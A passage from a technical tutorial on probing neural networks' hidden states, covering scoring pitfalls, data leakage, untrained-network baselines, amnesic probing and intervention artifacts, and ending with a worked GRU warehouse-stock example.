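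A probe's chance level also depends on how it is scored. Sion first planned to count a pair of tasks as correct only if the probe was right on both, taking 25 percent as chance. But the two correct answers always differ, so a probe that has no information but always gives opposite answers is right on both half the time. Sion found this in simulations and switched to scoring each task separately.

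Successive hidden states in an episode are often nearly identical. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of the steps to training, about 96 percent of the test steps have a direct neighbour in the training data, and a probe can succeed by reproducing that neighbour's label. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) avoids most of this problem by assigning whole trajectories to either training or testing. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) tests a probe that decides when a recurrent language model should stop computing. The researchers removed every step of a question from the training data before testing on that question. The probe still identified 29 of 48 stopping points, or 60 percent, while predicting stops at random at the same rate would be expected to identify 37 percent.

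Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes data in which each example has a near-copy with the opposite label. When a random split separated these pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24 percent, well below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56 percent.

Finally, a probe may fail on behaviour that was rare in its training data. Labels such as "the next push off this square" depend on what the agent later does, so Bush and colleagues fitted new probes to every saved version of their agent. Taufeeque and colleagues interpreted the box probe's low score at the start of pacing cycles as a sign of an unfinished plan. But if the probe learned mostly from ordinary play, its score may also be low because it fits the hidden states in cycles less well. A probe fitted only to steps near cycles could help separate these explanations.

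| Choice | Typical effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear probe | Too high if the probe computes the quantity | Same probe on raw inputs and on an untrained network |
| Linear probe | Too low if the encoding is curved | Small non-linear probe with the same baselines |
| Many weights | Too high through memorising | Selectivity or description length |
| Future event as target | Too high if present facts predict it | Decoder that reads only the current input |
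| Coarse class | Higher than for exact values | Report both, with an ideal observer's score |
| One layer, or hidden state only | Too low if the information is elsewhere | Add the cell state and other layers |
| Whole board, or all layers joined | Too high if the probe combines the parts | Widen the raw-input probe equally |
| Early steps included | Too high or too low | Separate score for each step |
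| Few examples or a strong penalty | Too low | Test with a planted answer |
| Rare classes | Overall accuracy too high | Precision and recall for each class |
| Random split of steps | Usually too high | Hold out whole episodes |
| Unfamiliar behaviour | Too low | Refit the probe on that behaviour |

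## What a probe's success or failure shows

Even a well-fitted, correctly scored probe leaves open why it succeeded. The network calculates its hidden state from the inputs, so anything that follows from the inputs may be recoverable from the hidden state, whether or not training put it there. In terms of mutual information, for inputs X, hidden state H and any quantity Z,

I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

The hidden state can't contain more information about Z than the inputs do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that it contains just as much if different inputs always lead to different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models meet this condition, both at their random starting weights and after training. They also reconstructed exact input texts from activations.

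The proof doesn't cover recurrent networks, which have to fit a growing sequence into a vector of fixed size. But two different input sequences rarely give a recurrent network exactly the same hidden state either. Finding a sum's running total in the hidden state therefore shows very little. The more informative questions are whether training made the total easier to read, whether it did so because the target requires the total, and whether the network uses it.

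### Comparisons that narrow down the explanation

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy the architecture can provide without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the paper, a simple probe similarly predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights.

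Probe scores vary between untrained networks, so comparing the trained network with just one isn't enough. If the trained network were no different from B untrained ones, it would have the highest score with probability 1/(B + 1). Outscoring all of 20 untrained networks is therefore enough to meet the usual 5 percent threshold. The comparison also depends on how researchers draw the random weights, as it did in the odour task.

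A decoder that reads only the inputs shows how much of a probe's result the decoder could produce without the network's activations. For a recurrent network, it can read just the latest input, which shows what the probe could do without any memory, or the whole sequence so far, which shows whether the probe could calculate the quantity itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* made a comparison of the first kind for the language model BERT. BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech than the word alone in only five of eleven languages.

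Checkpoints from earlier in training share the final network's starting weights, and probing them shows when the quantity became readable. If it became readable while the network's answers were still poor, and the probe score then stayed the same as the answers improved, mastering the task can't explain why it is readable. If the probe score and the answers improved together, the training target may be the reason, but many other things change during training. Lambrechts and colleagues had stronger evidence, because information about relevant variables rose while information about irrelevant ones fell.

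The strictest comparison is with a network trained on the same inputs but with a target that doesn't require the quantity being probed. That target should require about as much memory as the original one. A network trained to report only the last symbol of a sum could discard nearly everything before it, and almost any other network would seem to have learned the running total by comparison.

### Encoded without being needed

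*Probing the Probing Paradigm* used this kind of comparison on LSTMs trained to classify whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The comparison network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Word vectors at the start of training | Tense probe, ordinary pairs | Tense probe, past tense only |
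|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Random | 63.9% | 62.9% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The probe did almost as well when tense was useless for the task as when it was useful, so most of its success had nothing to do with what the task required. Much of it came from the pretrained word vectors. A network that starts from pretrained parts has in effect learned two tasks, and probing can't show which of them produced a result.

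The researchers then trained an LSTM to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and as noise inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer hidden units. A large network can encode information that its task doesn't require, so a successful probe of a fifteen-unit GRU, like those that Hupkes and colleagues trained on sums, is somewhat better evidence that the network uses the information than the same score from a network with thousands of units.

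These comparisons don't rule out the possibility that a probe detects a related quantity instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually identifies individual words. It proposes reconstructing the activations from the candidate properties instead.

### Present but unused

Information can also be relevant to the task without influencing the output. Ma and Rui tested this in their rhyming couplets by replacing the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this redirected Gemma-3-27B to the other rhyme in 63 percent of completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although probes could read the coming rhyme there. Replacing the activation at the rhyming word itself did affect those models. They apparently retrieve the rhyme directly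 from that earlier position, which a recurrent network can't do.

A network may also give a wrong answer while a probe recovers the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct value in 74 percent of cases where the model had chosen the wrong one, compared with about 2 percent by chance. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM was trained to restore missing word endings in Basque. Its hidden states largely contained the grammatical information it needed, even when it predicted the wrong ending. However, the Basque probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of that information themselves.

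### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it. They fitted a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used from BERT's representations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

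Removing information about fine-grained parts of speech cut word accuracy from 94 to 12 percent, while random deletion cut it to 56 percent. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

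The result for phrases comes from a test in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the starts and ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, slightly more than random deletion did. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries to some extent when predicting a hidden word.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and found that the removal method was too destructive. They compared it with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction for each class, the difference between its average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word accuracy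 after each removal, with the result of the matching random deletion in brackets.

| Property removed | Repeated deletion | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated deletion, random directions did more damage than the chosen ones for two of the three properties. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information took 765 projections, and BERT's activations have only 768 entries, so little could have survived whether the directions were random or chosen. The newer methods show that BERT uses all three properties, but that removing them does much less damage than the original study suggested.

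Even this control is fairly weak. Deleting 45 random directions out of 768 removes about 6 percent of the variation on average, while the directions between class averages may account for more. A stricter control would delete unrelated directions that account for as much variation as those between class averages.

If removing a property has no effect, the network may still use it. These methods delete only linear information, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. The network may also have a second copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that other pathways can compensate for a deletion, so each copy may look unnecessary when researchers remove only that copy.

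### Nudging an LSTM towards the right verb

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) changed a property instead of deleting it. They tested a two-layer LSTM language model on choosing between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest", sometimes with other nouns between the subject and the verb. They trained linear probes to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the upper layer's hidden state were right 90 percent of the time in sentences where the LSTM gave the correct form a higher probability, and 62 percent of the time where it didn't.

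The difference appeared at the subject, before any misleading noun. The researchers therefore paused the network after the subject, calculated the probe's error L against the correct label, and moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that reduced it:

h′ = h − 0.5 ∂L/∂h

They did the same to the cell state, in both layers, and then let the network continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher score (−5.70) than "suggests" (−5.75). After the change, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" scored −5.69. The LSTM's predictions for the words in between hardly changed.

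The researchers supplied the correct answer through the probe, so the gain doesn't mean that the LSTM had the right information and ignored it. But later steps responded to the altered states as expected, which a probe score alone could not have shown. Probes at later steps also read the number more accurately after the change, so the LSTM had carried the correction forward.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

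Recurrent networks provide an exact reference for tests that replace part of the hidden state. If a researcher replaces everything that passes from one step to the next, including an LSTM's cell state, with the values from a run on another input, the network must answer as if it had read the beginning of that input followed by the rest of the current one. Replacing only one direction in the state should normally have a smaller effect, or about the same effect if that direction contains all the relevant information.

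Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that directions chosen by training often have a larger effect than the whole state. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, looks for a direction that produces the desired answer when copied from one run to another. In one small language model, copying such a direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so copying the rest of the state must have moved the answer in the opposite direction by about twice the whole-state effect. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction is the right one.

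Copying a direction's value from one run into another can produce the right output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a three-unit network. The first and third units copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The units are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Copying the value along an equal mixture of the first two units from the second run into the first gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 5, which is correct for an input of 5. But the change in output comes entirely from the second unit, which is zero in every normal run. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only that unit, and copying it alone changes nothing.

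Interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods do this, and constructed a case in which the result is misleading. In their example, one unit outputs x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ when that is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs zero for every natural input, including (0, 0, 1, 0), which belongs to class B. Adding the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which alone switches the network's decision to class A. The network never reaches class A this way on natural inputs, so the switch is misleading evidence that it uses the average difference.

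Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to detect such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions relied on them. An activation's distance from normal activations was a poor indicator of whether an intervention used a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, the interventions that did tended to be closer to the nearest normal activation than the others.

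A better test was to restrict later units to their normal ranges and check whether the effect disappeared. This worked well when the hidden pathway drove single units outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one experiment where the researchers kept the search away from the directions most likely to contain the real signal. The problem may be rare for simple swaps and more common when an algorithm searches hard for any direction that works.

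### Reading a failed probe

A probe can only establish a minimum for how much information the hidden state contains about a label. A yes-or-no label contains one bit if both answers are equally likely. If the probe's predictions have an average log loss of 0.4 bits per label, the hidden state contains at least 0.6 bits about the label. If the average loss is one bit, the minimum is zero, and the hidden state may contain anything from no information about the label to the complete answer.

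*Probing the Probing Paradigm* suggests that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, and Elazar and colleagues argue that a model can't use information if a probe for it does no better than chance. Their argument holds only if the probe can detect the information in whatever form the network uses, and a linear probe misses some forms.

Too little data is the easiest explanation for a low probe score to check. If the score is still rising when the researcher goes from 2,000 examples to 4,000, the probe hasn't reached its limit. If the score has levelled off, the researcher can test whether the linear probe was too weak by training a small non-linear one and comparing it with the same baselines.

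The form of the encoding can also change over time. Giulianelli and colleagues fitted a separate probe at each step from subject to verb and tested it at all the others. Probes fitted at the subject worked poorly a few words later, although probes fitted at those later steps still recovered the number. A researcher who used only a probe fitted at the subject might have concluded that the LSTM had lost the information.

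The network may instead track a different quantity that works equally well for computing the target. Researchers can address this by probing for several candidate quantities, as Hupkes and colleagues did with their two strategies.

A recurrent network's behaviour can show whether its hidden state contains the information. A researcher can take two beginnings that differ in the quantity and follow both with the same ending. If the network's answers differ as they should, its hidden state must have kept something that distinguishes the beginnings. If the answers stay the same for every ending where they should differ, and the two hidden states are nearly identical, the network probably doesn't distinguish the beginnings. It is also more plausible that the information is absent when the network performs badly, as Allchin's agents did on parity, or when the target can be computed without the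 quantity.

### From results to conclusions

Suppose a GRU reads how many crates are delivered to a warehouse and how many are ordered from it on each of thirty days. Its only training target is the total number of crates that the warehouse couldn't supply. If there are 4 crates in stock, 3 arrive and customers order 9, the warehouse runs out and is 2 short. The stock level is never a target, but a perfect network has to keep track of it, because it affects later shortages.

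A researcher fits a linear probe for the stock level and compares its R² with that of the same probe on untrained GRUs, on the raw inputs so far, on an early version of the GRU, and on a GRU trained to report total orders. They also find pairs of histories with the same shortage up to day 15 but stocks of 12 and 2 crates. Both histories then receive the same inputs for fifteen days, and the stock runs out in both. The correct total shortage is therefore 10 crates higher for the history with 2 crates.

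The table shows possible results. A "probe edit" changes the state from the 12-crate history just enough for the probe's output to be 2 crates, and a "full swap" replaces that state with the state from the other history.

| Result | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Trained GRU 0.92, untrained GRUs 0.90 | The stock is readable, but there is little sign that training contributed |
| Trained GRU 0.92, raw inputs 0.91 | The probe may be calculating the stock itself |
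| Trained GRU 0.92, early version 0.91 with poor answers | The stock became readable before the GRU mastered the task, so mastery doesn't explain it |
| Trained GRU 0.92, GRU trained on total orders 0.89 | Training made the stock readable, but probably not because the target needs it |
| Trained GRU 0.92, all four comparisons below 0.60 | Training on shortages made the stock readable; whether the GRU uses it is unknown |
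| As above; probe edit adds 7.8 to the answer, full swap 9.6, random edit of the same size 0.3 | The GRU probably uses the stock information that the probe found |
| As above, but the probe edit adds 16 | The edit does more than normal processing would, so check whether it activates an unusual pathway |
| As above, but the probe edit adds 0.2 | The state contains what the answer needs, but the GRU reads it from another direction or has a second copy |
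| Linear probe 0.10, full swap adds 9.6 | The GRU has the stock or something equivalent, in a form that the probe misses |
| Linear probe 0.10, small non-linear probe 0.12, no gain from more data, full swap adds 0.1 | The GRU probably doesn't track the stock, and its answers should be wrong when the stock matters |
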